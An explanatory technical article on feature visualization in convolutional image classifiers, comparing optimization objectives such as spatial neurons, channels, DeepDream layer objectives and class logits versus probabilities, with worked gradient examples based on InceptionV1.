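# What to maximize in feature visualization: neurons, channels, directions, classes, combinations and given images

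## How an image is optimized, and what in the network can be its target

Feature visualization is a way of studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks a quantity inside a trained network, such as the output of one of its detectors, and a program adjusts the pixels of an image to make that quantity as large as possible. The resulting image shows something that the network responds to strongly. The quantity is called the *objective*. It can be, for example, a single number deep inside the network, the score for a class such as "ladybug", a mixture of several detectors, or the similarity to a given photograph. Different objectives produce different images from the same network, and those images support different conclusions about it.

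### A layer as a block of numbers

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and puts out a score for every class in its training data. Between the two lie the layers, most of which, in the networks discussed here, are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of *filters*, small arrays of weights whose values come from training. Each filter moves across the output of the previous layer. At every position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. For filter z at position (x, y), moving one step at a time, the result is

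pre[x, y, z] = b_z + Σ w_z[i, j, k] · input[x + i, y + j, k]

where the sum runs over the offsets i and j inside the filter and over every channel k of the previous layer. The layer then passes this number through a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive values alone and sets negative ones to zero: a[x, y, z] = max(0, pre[x, y, z]). The value before this step is the *pre-ReLU activation*, and the value after it is the *activation*.

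The layer's output is a three-dimensional block of activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes it as a cube in which x and y give the position in the image and z gives the channel. A single cell is a *spatial neuron*, which is one filter's response at one position. All the cells with the same z make up a *channel*, which is one filter's response at every position. All the cells at one position form a vector with one number per channel. This vector lies in the layer's *activation space*, which has one axis per channel. A *direction* in that space is a particular mixture of channels, and a direction along one axis corresponds to a single channel. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels has 103,488 spatial neurons and a 528-dimensional activation space.

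Each spatial neuron depends on only part of the image, its *receptive field*. In the first layer, this is the patch under the filter. In later layers it is wider, because each filter combines neighbouring outputs that each cover a patch. The part that matters in practice, the "effective" receptive field, can be smaller than the full receptive field.

The network's final layer computes one number S_c, called a *logit*, for each class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), so a class's probability depends on the logits of all the other classes as well as its own.

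### InceptionV1 and its notation

Most of the published examples come from one network, GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it as an entry to that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network has 22 layers with weights, and all of its convolutions use ReLU. It starts with some ordinary convolutions, followed by nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling path side by side (pooling keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood), then stacks the results into one block of channels.

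Researchers call the outputs of these modules mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, in order of depth. The grid of positions shrinks from 28 × 28 in mixed3a to 7 × 7 in mixed5b, while the number of channels rises from 256 to 1,024. The filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list also determine the receptive fields. A filter in the first layer covers 7 × 7 pixels. Receptive fields in mixed3a are between 27 and 59 pixels across, depending on the branch of the module, and those in mixed4a are at most 171. By mixed4b the widest span 235 pixels, more than the 224-pixel input.

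Channels at different depths respond to different things. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* contains images for every channel from mixed3a onwards. In the first two of these modules, the images are mostly local textures. Dog eyes, lettering and birds appear in mixed4a, and palm trees, wheels and dogs on leads appear in mixed4c. The images in mixed5b are mostly collages that make little sense.

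A channel's label is usually its layer followed by its number. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of one family of units, uses "mixed3a:136" for channel 136 of layer mixed3a. In the tutorial for Lucid, a feature visualization library, the target "mixed4a_pre_relu:476" is channel 476 of mixed4a before the ReLU.

The word "neuron" causes a lot of confusion. The same tutorial describes visualizing a neuron as easy, then maximizes a whole channel. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. But a channel in mixed4d contains 196 spatial neurons, and maximizing one of them is a different problem from maximizing their average. "Channel" and "spatial neuron" are unambiguous, and "unit" works where either would fit.

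Researchers still study InceptionV1, although it is old. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers. These re-express a layer's activations as combinations of many directions, with only a few active at once. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, did the same for mixed4a to mixed4e. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses InceptionV1 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and adds that the cause is still under investigation. Clear images from InceptionV1 are therefore weak evidence that another network would give equally clear ones.

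### The optimization loop

One way to find out what activates a unit is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones with the highest activation. Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with this method. The photographs may not include the most informative images, and it is often unclear which part of a photograph activates the unit. If the photograph shows a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. Building an image from scratch avoids these two problems in principle, because the image contains only what raises the objective or was in the starting noise.

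The general name for this is *activation maximization*. With f(x) for the objective as a function of the image x, and R(x) for a penalty on images that look unnatural, the problem is to find

x* = arg max over x of [ f(x) − R(x) ].

The network's weights stay frozen throughout. One pass through the procedure goes like this:

1. Start from an image x₀ of random noise.
2. Run the image forward through the network and read off the objective.
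3. Run backpropagation to obtain the gradient of f − R with respect to the pixels. It gives, for every color value of every pixel, how fast the total would rise if that value increased slightly.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction of its gradient: x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂(f − R)/∂x, where ε is the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the objective stops rising or the program reaches a set number of steps.

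Activation maximization uses the same method as ordinary training, except that it changes the image instead of the weights. The number of steps depends on preference and available compute. For example, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000.

The ReLU in step 3 passes the gradient back only where its input was positive, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains. If the starting noise leaves a unit below zero, its activation after the ReLU is zero, the gradient is also zero, and the image never begins to change. The activation before the ReLU doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to use it as the target.

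Without restrictions on the image, optimization tends to produce high-frequency noise that strongly activates the target but that no person can recognize. Nguyen and colleagues' survey shows an example, a patch of static that a network classified as "bell pepper". Practical methods therefore restrict the image by applying the penalty R, by randomly shifting and rotating the image before each step, or by using a generator that produces realistic pictures. A comparison between objectives has to use the same restriction for each.

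### Where the method comes from

The term and the basic method go back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). Erhan and colleagues fixed the size of the image instead of subtracting a penalty, and searched among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ for the one that makes the unit's activation largest. They took the activation before the nonlinearity, as the sum of the unit's inputs plus its bias.

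Some such limit is necessary. For example, the value of a first-layer unit is linear in the image, w · x + b, so doubling the contrast doubles the first term and there is no maximum. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best image is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the filter. Replacing the fixed norm with a penalty of λ‖x‖² gives x* = w/(2λ), the same picture at a different contrast. For a linear unit, then, activation maximization only recovers the weights. It becomes useful deeper in the network, where no single filter connects the unit to the pixels.

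Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of small, non-convolutional network, trained on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran the optimization for each unit from nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of its input and could easily have many separate peaks. On 20 × 20 patches, however, the optimization no longer settled on a single solution. Nguyen and colleagues report that in later work too, runs from different random images often converge to similar results, but nothing guarantees this, and an optimized image is only one local maximum.

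Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a large convolutional classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so. They maximized the score of a class minus the penalty λ‖x‖². Erhan and colleagues had worked with networks trained without labels, in which nobody knows beforehand what a given unit represents. In a classifier, each output unit corresponds to a named class, so Simonyan and colleagues knew which unit to maximize.

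Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made the choice of objective a subject in its own right in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. They presented five objectives side by side (one neuron, one channel, a whole layer, a class logit and a class probability) and wrote that the core question in this kind of work is what one wants examples of. They added that many other objectives were possible. The same loop also works beyond convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi run it on a vision transformer, where one hidden dimension, taken across all the patches of the image, takes the place of a channel.

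### The possible targets

The table below gives the main choices. In the formulas, a[x, y, z] is the activation of the chosen layer (usually before the ReLU) for the image being optimized, "mean" averages over all positions, and a⁰ is the layer's block of activations for a given photograph.

| Target | Objective to maximize | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial neuron | a[x, y, z] | What pattern at this one place excites the detector? |
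| Channel | mean a[·, ·, z] | What pattern excites the detector across the whole image? |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ a[x, y, z]² | What makes the layer as a whole respond more strongly? |
| Class logit | S_c | What counts as evidence for class c? |
| Class probability | exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k) | What makes class c likely compared with the other classes? |
| Direction v | Σ_z v_z · mean a[·, ·, z] | What excites this particular mixture of channels? |
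| Negative of a unit | −a[x, y, z] or −mean a[·, ·, z] | What pushes the unit's value down? |
| Two channels together | mean a[·, ·, z₁] + mean a[·, ·, z₂] | What image excites both, and how do their patterns combine? |
| One facet of a unit | the unit's activation plus a term favouring one kind of image | What does this one of the unit's several preferred kinds of image look like? |
| Activations of a photograph (inversion) | −‖a − a⁰‖² | What information about the photograph does the layer keep? |
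| Activations of a photograph, exaggerated (caricature) | a · a⁰, often weighted by cosine similarity | What in the photograph does the layer respond to? |
| One unit, starting from a photograph (accentuation) | the unit's activation minus a penalty for moving away from the photograph | What change to this photograph would excite the unit more? |

Some published formulas differ in ways that don't change the optimal image. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the documentation of another code library, defines the channel objective as an average over positions. A sum would have its maximum at the same image, as long as the weight of any penalty is multiplied by the number of positions.

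Other differences between objectives change the image completely, and linear units are again the simplest example. If two units have weights w₁ and w₂ and the norm of the image is fixed, maximizing the first unit gives the pattern w₁. Minimizing it gives −w₁, the same pattern with light and dark exchanged. Maximizing the sum of the two units gives an image along w₁ + w₂, which may look like neither w₁ nor w₂. The weights are the same in all three cases, and only the objective differs. In a deep network, the images can no longer be derived from one another by adding and flipping signs, so the only way to see what an objective produces is to run the optimization.

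We also can't learn from an optimized image alone about anything its objective leaves out. An objective that maximizes one unit's activation has no term for the other units, so the resulting image may excite many of them just as much. Erhan and colleagues tested for this separately by feeding each unit's optimal pattern back into the network and recording how strongly every unit in the layer responded. They found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they had come from, though they used small networks and simple images.

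## One position, a whole channel or a whole layer

One channel of an Inception module produces between 49 and 784 numbers for a single image. The spatial neuron objective uses one of these numbers, and the channel objective uses their average. The layer objective, known from the DeepDream program, uses every channel at once. The gradients of these objectives explain why the images they produce look so different. In the formulas below, H and W are the height and width of the grid of positions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

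| Target | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial neuron | a[x, y, z] | ∇a[x, y, z] |
| Channel | (1/HW) Σ_{x,y} a[x, y, z] | (1/HW) Σ_{x,y} ∇a[x, y, z] |
| Layer | Σ_{x,y,z} a[x, y, z]² | 2 Σ_{x,y,z} a[x, y, z] · ∇a[x, y, z] |

### What each gradient does to the image

A spatial neuron's gradient is zero for every pixel outside its receptive field. If the program adjusts pixels directly, the pixels outside the field keep their starting noise, and the pattern appears as a single patch against that noise. In mixed3a the patch covers at most about 7% of the image, whereas from mixed4b onwards a neuron near the centre can change the whole image.

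The channel gradient is the sum of such patches, one for each position. The filter has the same weights everywhere, so moving a pattern across the image moves the response without changing its strength, except near the borders. Each additional copy of the pattern that fits therefore raises the average. Lucent's documentation gives the same reason for expecting averaging to repeat the feature and a spatial neuron to produce it only once. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the channel images for mixed3a as a tiling of small receptive fields.

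There isn't room for a copy at every position, because neighbouring positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart and their receptive fields are at least 27 pixels across. A typical pixel therefore affects nine or more positions. The optimization has to space the copies so that they don't interfere too much, and their final positions depend partly on the starting noise. Since a regular arrangement in a channel image can come from the averaging alone, it doesn't show that the unit detects a repeating texture. Optimizing one spatial neuron of the same channel is a useful check, because any repetition inside a single receptive field must have a cause other than the averaging.

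The gradient of the layer objective weights each unit's gradient ∇a by its activation a. Suppose two units depend on separate patches of the image, are equally sensitive to their pixels, and have activations of 4 and 1. A step along the gradient of their mean adds the same amount to both, so they might rise to 5 and 2. A step along the gradient of the sum of squares adds four times as much to the first unit, so they might rise to 6 and 1.5. A unit with zero activation contributes nothing to this gradient. The layer objective therefore strengthens whatever is already active, so the result depends on the starting image.

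### How pooling distributes the gradient

A small example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a channel has only 3 × 3 positions, with these values before the ReLU:

```
 4   1  -2
 1   2  -3
-1  -3   1
```

The ReLU then sets the four negative values to zero. The next table shows how much weight each objective puts on raising the value at each position.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the 4 | Weight on the 2 | Weight on each 1 | Weight on each negative value |
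|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial neuron at the centre | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean before the ReLU | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Mean after the ReLU | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Maximum | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squares after the ReLU | 23 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The mean gives a position at 4 the same weight as a position at 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the strongest position, so it behaves like a spatial neuron whose location depends on the starting image. The sum of squares is between the two, giving 8/18 of the weight (44%) to the strongest position and 11% to each of the weakest active ones.

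This also determines when an objective favours many weak patterns over one strong pattern. Suppose one image produces an activation of s at n positions, another produces an activation of S at a single position, and both produce zero elsewhere. The first image has the higher mean if n·s > S, the higher sum of squares if √n·s > S, and the higher maximum only if s > S. With nine positions and s = 1, the single pattern needs an activation above 9 to score higher on the mean, above 3 on the sum of squares, and above 1 on the maximum. On a 14 × 14 grid the first two thresholds would be 196 and 14, though overlap between receptive fields makes it hard to fill every position. An image that maximizes a channel's mean may therefore not contain the pattern that most strongly activates the filter at any one position.

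Most libraries still use the average. Lucent makes the averaged channel its default objective, and a PyTorch library called visual also takes the mean over positions. The *Feature Visualization* documentation page for Xplique, a library for Keras models, describes the channel function only as a way to "maximise a channel" and doesn't specify whether it averages.

Whether you sum or average hardly matters for a channel on its own, but it can matter a lot when objectives are combined. One of Xplique's examples adds a logit to three times a layer objective and then subtracts five times a channel objective. On a 14 × 14 grid, summing over the channel instead of averaging would give the last term 196 times as much weight.

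### Which of the three to use

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. Experiments that test whether people can predict a network's responses from such images have generally used it too. It suits early layers, where patterns are so small that a single copy would fill only a tiny part of a large image. The repeated copies also show how the pattern varies, since each has slightly different surroundings.

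The case for the channel objective weakens with depth. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at the neuron objective in mixed4c, where the features are complex enough that it "can often help". A likely reason is that the 196 spatial neurons of a channel share nearly the same pixels, since positions in mixed4c are 16 pixels apart and many of their receptive fields cover most of the image. If a unit responds to a dog on a lead, the best image for one position has room for the dog, the lead and some background. The best image for the channel average is a compromise between 196 such scenes, each centred at a different position, so a single position is the better first choice for units like this.

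A spatial neuron is also the right target for studying anything that depends on position. Convolutional layers commonly pad the edge of their input with zeros so that the filter still fits at the border. Part of the input to a spatial neuron in a corner is therefore fixed at zero, and its optimal image may differ from that of the same filter at the centre. Comparing the optimal images for the two positions would reveal any difference, which optimizing the channel average would hide.

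Averages over small grids are especially sensitive to border effects. The outermost ring holds 108 of the 784 positions in mixed3a, or 14%, but 24 of the 49 in mixed5b, or almost half. Some code leaves out the border for this reason. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), an example program for the Keras library, drops the two outermost rows and columns on each side from the objective. On a 7 × 7 grid, that would leave only nine positions.

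In Lucent, the neuron objective uses the centre position by default. If the grid has an even number of rows and columns, it uses the bottom right of the four middle positions. Lucent also has an objective that covers a window of chosen width and height.

In practice, many programs shift the image randomly before each step to suppress noise, which blurs the distinction between neighbouring positions. On a 14 × 14 grid over a 224-pixel image, a shift of 32 pixels moves the picture by two positions, so the optimization has to find a pattern that works across a small neighbourhood.

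### DeepDream

The layer objective became famous before most of the others. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, described it as telling the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Nobody specifies the feature to amplify. The program takes any photograph, runs it through the network up to a chosen layer, and changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer detected.

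The process feeds on itself. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the change makes it more like a bird, the response to birds grows, and the next change is larger. After enough steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky. The squared objective has exactly this property, because the activation multiplies its own gradient. (Keeping that factor fixed at the photograph's original activations gives the dot product behind caricatures.)

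Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code on July 1, 2015, in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), after questions from programmers and artists. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, runs GoogLeNet, with the output of mixed4c as the default target. One step works as follows:

1. Shift the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
2. Run it forward to the chosen layer.
3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the activations themselves, and backpropagate to the pixels.
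4. Rescale the result so that the average pixel value changes by 1.5 (on a scale of 0 to 255), add it to the image, and undo the shift.

The program takes ten such steps at each of four image sizes, each 1.4 times as large as the last, so that details form at several scales. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm of the layer, √(Σ a²), but step 3 uses the gradient of ½ Σ a². This doesn't change the result, because the two gradients point in the same direction and step 4 removes any difference in length.

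Maximizing a lower layer adds strokes and simple ornaments to the photograph, while maximizing a higher layer adds complex features or whole objects. The result also depends heavily on the photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear in images of leaves. The training data also limits what can appear. A network trained mostly on animals turned clouds into mixtures such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Dog-Fish".

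Repeating the process weakens the photograph's influence. The notebook contains a loop that enlarges each result by about 5% and feeds it back into the program, for a hundred rounds. After a while the original image no longer matters, and random noise works equally well as a start. Some patterns still appear more often than others. The notebook describes this as a sign of "basins of attraction", meaning that many different images lead to the same few results. But how often a pattern appears in the loop isn't a good measure of its importance to the classifier, because the loop's images are very different from ordinary photographs.

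The notebook can also steer the result with a second image, the guide. For each position in the current image, the program finds the activation vector in the guide that has the largest dot product with the activation vector at that position, and uses the guide's vector as the gradient. With a picture of flowers as the guide, the sky develops details that resemble parts of the flowers, because the program no longer amplifies the image's own activations.

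Mordvintsev and colleagues present DeepDream as a way to get a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are, and it is hard to claim much more for it. For mixed4c, the objective adds up the squares of all 100,352 activations across 512 channels, so a bird in the resulting image doesn't identify the channels that respond to birds. The absence of a bird is only weak evidence that the layer has no such channels, since perhaps nothing in the photograph activated them. Google's 2018 post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* described DeepDream as having grown into "a small art movement" and contrasted it with later work that shows what individual neurons do.

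The name "DeepDream" now covers several objectives. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (izgzhen, 2018), a notebook that also uses GoogLeNet, maximizes the mean of the squared activations in mixed4c. fchollet adds up the squared activations from four layers of a newer network, InceptionV3, and gives the deeper layers more weight. TensorFlow's tutorial *DeepDream* maximizes the plain mean of the activations in two layers. Xplique's layer objective uses the mean of the absolute values by default, with the plain mean as an alternative. Lucent doesn't list a layer objective.

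| Implementation | Layer objective | Weight on an activation a > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | L2 norm | proportional to a |
| izgzhen | mean of a² | proportional to a |
| fchollet | sum of a² without the border, divided by layer size | proportional to a |
| TensorFlow | mean of a | the same for every a |
| Xplique | mean of \|a\|, or mean of a | the same for every a |

If the layer's output comes after a ReLU, the plain mean still amplifies only units that are already active. But it gives a barely active unit as much weight as a strongly active one, so it is less likely to build on the most prominent pattern. Two images labeled "DeepDream" may therefore differ because of the objective, even if the network, layer and photograph are the same.

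### Before or after the ReLU

izgzhen's notebook targets channels before the ReLU because, according to a comment in it, inactive units have zero gradient. After the ReLU, an inactive spatial neuron gives the optimizer no gradient at all, while a channel loses only the gradient from its inactive positions. In the 3 × 3 example, the mean after the ReLU puts no weight on the four negative positions, so those parts of the canvas may stay empty unless a pattern growing nearby pushes their activations above zero.

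Maximizing the value before the ReLU has its own, smaller drawback. Raising a position from −3 to −1 increases the mean, but the next layer receives zero in both cases. Some of the optimization may therefore go into changes that don't affect the rest of the network.

The problem is worse in the first layer. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour in a row of eight pixels with values between 0 and 1. Before the ReLU, the seven responses add up to the last pixel minus the first, so a single edge from 0 to 1 and the striped row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 both total 1. After the ReLU, the edge still totals 1 but the stripes total 4. A channel image therefore fills with copies only if there is a nonlinearity between the pixels and the objective. In mixed3a and later layers the earlier ReLUs provide it, so a target before the final ReLU still works.

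The sum of squares works better on activations after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the square of a unit at −3 would have a gradient of −6, so the optimization would push the unit further down. The image would then mix patterns that excite units with patterns that inhibit them. izgzhen's notebook uses a pre-ReLU target for single channels and the post-ReLU output of mixed4c for DeepDream. One objective in Lucid maximizes channel 9 of mixed5a before the ReLU and adds a term, computed on mixed5a after the ReLU, that makes several images differ from each other.

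A pre-ReLU target avoids only the final ReLU, and the ReLUs in all the earlier layers still block gradients. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) shows how serious this can be, using functions that are maximized by a plain white image. Pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If the function is the sum of ReLU(x) over all pixels, gradient ascent never changes a pixel that starts below zero, so the image stays partly dark.

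A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero, solves that case but not every case. Linse and colleagues also consider LReLU(x) + LReLU(−px), with p = 0.2 and s = 0.1. For positive x the derivative is 1 − ps = 0.98, so the pixel turns white. For negative x it is s − p = −0.1, so the pixel turns black and stays black, even though the function's value is 0.98 at white and only 0.1 at black.

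One remedy is to change the gradient without changing the network's output. Lucid does this with a "redirected" ReLU, and the library visual has a PyTorch version. During the first 16 iterations, if the ordinary gradient through a ReLU layer is zero for an entire image, the program lets through gradients that would raise the inactive units and blocks those that would lower them. After that, it returns to the ordinary ReLU.

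Linse and colleagues make the change permanent with ProxyGrad, which computes the activations with ordinary ReLUs and the gradients with a leaky slope. They tested it by maximizing class scores in ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier. After 10 steps without regularization, the target's activation averaged about 50, compared with 40 for the ordinary gradient. After 500 steps, it averaged about 330 compared with 300, or about 130 compared with 100 when light blurring and rotation were added. Using leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes tended to give lower activations than the original network, because it changes the function as well as the gradient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) also softens the ReLU's on-off switching only in the backward pass, and reports that simple gradient ascent then quickly produces interpretable features in several ImageNet networks.

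These results suggest that ordinary optimization often stops well short of the best image, at least for class scores in the networks tested. However, the slope of the modified gradient has to be chosen with care. With a slope of 0.3, far above the best range, ProxyGrad's images for the class "poncho" came to resemble animal faces. Linse and colleagues suspect this is because a dominant part of ResNet18 processes facial features.

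## Class scores before and after the softmax

Each output unit of a classifier corresponds to a named class, so anyone can compare an image that maximizes the "ladybug" unit with real ladybugs. Such images can maximize either the class's logit or its probability. They usually maximize the logit, although training adjusts the network to get the probabilities right.

### How the softmax changes the gradient

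Write z_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_k = z_k − LogSumExp(z), where LogSumExp(z) = log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The derivative of LogSumExp with respect to z_j is exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i), which is p_j. The derivative of log p_k is therefore 1 − p_k with respect to z_k and −p_j with respect to the logit z_j of any other class. By the chain rule, the derivatives of p_k are these two multiplied by p_k. The table also includes the log-odds, log(p_k / (1 − p_k)), which equals z_k minus the LogSumExp of the other classes' logits. The last column gives the derivatives for the first of three classes when the logits are 5, 5 and 0.

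| Objective | Derivative in z_k | Derivative in a rival's z_j | At logits (5, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z_k | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| log p_k | 1 − p_k | −p_j | 0.502, −0.498, −0.003 |
| p_k | p_k(1 − p_k) | −p_k p_j | 0.250, −0.248, −0.002 |
| Log-odds | 1 | −p_j / (1 − p_k) | 1, −0.993, −0.007 |

The gradient for the pixels is the sum of the logits' gradients, each weighted by the derivative of the objective with respect to that logit. For example, ∇log p_k = ∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j.

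With logits of 5, 5 and 0, the first class has a probability p₁ of about 0.498. Lowering the second logit by 5 raises this to about 0.987, and raising the first logit, z₁, by 5 raises it to about 0.993. Suppressing the second class therefore increases the probability almost as much as showing the first. After that suppression, showing the first class adds little, because the derivative of log p₁ with respect to z₁ has dropped from 0.502 to 0.013.

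This example has only one serious rival, while an ImageNet classifier has 999 rivals for every class. Suppose the target and one rival have scores of 5 and the other 998 classes have scores of 0. The target's probability is 0.115. Lowering the strong rival's score by 5 only raises this to 0.129, but raising the target's score by 5 raises it to 0.951. Suppression achieves the same result only if all 999 rivals drop by 5. Some patterns might do that, if they count as evidence against many classes. So the softmax makes suppression possible, but whether it is easier than raising the target's score depends on the network.

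### Simonyan's class images

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the optimization to concentrate on the chosen class. They started from an all-zero image, which for their network meant the average training image, and added that average back at the end. The resulting pictures combine different aspects of a class's appearance. Nguyen and colleagues point out that early class images often lack a coherent whole. For example, a "bell pepper" image may show several scattered pieces of pepper. This could mean that the network has learned only local features such as shiny green skin, but it could also come from changing pixels one at a time, which makes local features easier to produce than a whole object.

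Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability. The results "were not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning.

However, the penalty λ‖x‖² offers another explanation. The all-zero image scores at least zero on p_k − λ‖x‖², and p_k can't exceed 1, so the best image must satisfy λ‖x‖² ≤ 1. For log p_k, the limit is log 1000, or about 6.9, if the all-zero image gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability. The logit has no such limit, so with the same λ, an image that maximizes the probability may just be fainter. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 tutorial, maximizes log p_k with the same kind of penalty. It describes the images as mostly gray, with a few edges and color patterns at strategic locations, and attributes this to the penalty.

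### Suppressed rivals or a difficult optimization

*Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits. The standard explanation is that optimization can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. Alternatively, the softmax may just be hard to optimize through. The article describes a remedy from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, as optimizing the LogSumExp of the logits. LogSumExp alone doesn't favour any class, so the equivalent of the softmax objective must be z_k − LogSumExp(z), which is log p_k. In the article's experiments, the remedy seemed no better than using the raw probabilities.

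This is useful evidence, even though the article gives no measurements for it. At any given image, the gradient of p_k is the gradient of log p_k multiplied by p_k, so the two differ only in length. In a network with 1,000 classes, p_k is about 0.001 at the start, so maximizing it with a fixed step size would hardly change the image at first. Maximizing log p_k removes this factor, so it should have solved the problem if short gradients were the cause.

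Some optimizers, including the widely used Adam, remove most of this difference. Adam keeps a running average m of each pixel's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, and changes the pixel in proportion to m/√v. Multiplying all the gradients by 0.001 also multiplies m and √v by 0.001, so the step stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some difference remains because p_k changes during the run. The DeepDream notebook's rule, which rescales every step to the same average size, removes the difference completely.

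The factor p_k is therefore unlikely to have caused the poor images, whether the experiments used plain gradient ascent or Adam. With plain gradient ascent, maximizing log p_k would have removed the factor, but the images still didn't improve. With Adam, the factor would hardly have mattered, but probabilities still gave worse images than logits.

Two possible causes remain, and both apply to p_k and log p_k. One is the subtraction of the rivals' gradients. The other is saturation, in which the derivatives of both objectives shrink towards zero as p_k approaches 1, whereas the logit's derivative stays at 1. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) shows that, for 1,000 adversarial examples, the highest logit kept rising as the optimization continued while the softmax output stayed flat. Adam only partly corrects for saturation because, with its usual settings, v averages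 over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so the updates get smaller when the gradient drops quickly.

Maximizing the log-odds would help separate the two causes, because the log-odds subtract the rivals' gradients in the same proportions as log p_k but don't saturate. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) uses them for a similar reason, to choose between image crops whose probabilities are all close to 1. Saturation would be the more likely cause if log-odds images looked as good as logit images, and the rivals' gradients would be if they looked as poor as probability images.

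In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues suggest that maximizing p_k may give poor results because the optimization is ill-conditioned, not because p_k also depends on the other classes. They report that log p_k works well in practice, perhaps because the factor p_k no longer multiplies the gradient of the logit. This seems to conflict with *Feature Visualization*, but the evidence comes from a different setup. Their method adds a fixed multiple of the gradient at each step, so the factor p_k would matter there. It also uses a learned model of natural images, which limits how an image can suppress other classes.

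### The case for probabilities

A learned model of natural images also provides the main theoretical argument for probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability density of image x among natural images. By Bayes' rule, the density of x among images of class k satisfies

log p(x | k) = log p(x) + log p_k(x) + a constant.

An image that scores highly on this sum is both realistic and typical of the class according to the classifier. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* turns the formula into an update with three parts:

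1. Move the image towards a denoised version of itself. A network trained to remove noise supplies this version, and the difference between it and the image approximates the gradient of log p(x).
2. Move along the gradient of log p_k.
3. Add a little random noise, so that repeated steps sample many images of the class instead of settling on one.

Using z_k in the second step would give a different result, because z_k = log p_k + LogSumExp(z). The extra term is larger for images that raise the logits in general, whether or not they make class k more probable. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) interprets LogSumExp(z) as the classifier's unnormalized estimate of log p(x). On this interpretation, a logit already includes a model of natural images, so adding a separate one would count log p(x) twice.

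*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula. Among image distributions that reach a required average score s(x), it finds the one closest to the distribution of natural images. The solution is proportional to p(x)·exp(β·s(x)), where β sets how strongly the score affects the distribution. With s = log p_k and β = 1, this is Bayes' rule again. Using the class logit as s, with the same β, would multiply the Bayesian result by Σ_j exp(z_j). The paper's experiments use features inside a vision model, not classes.

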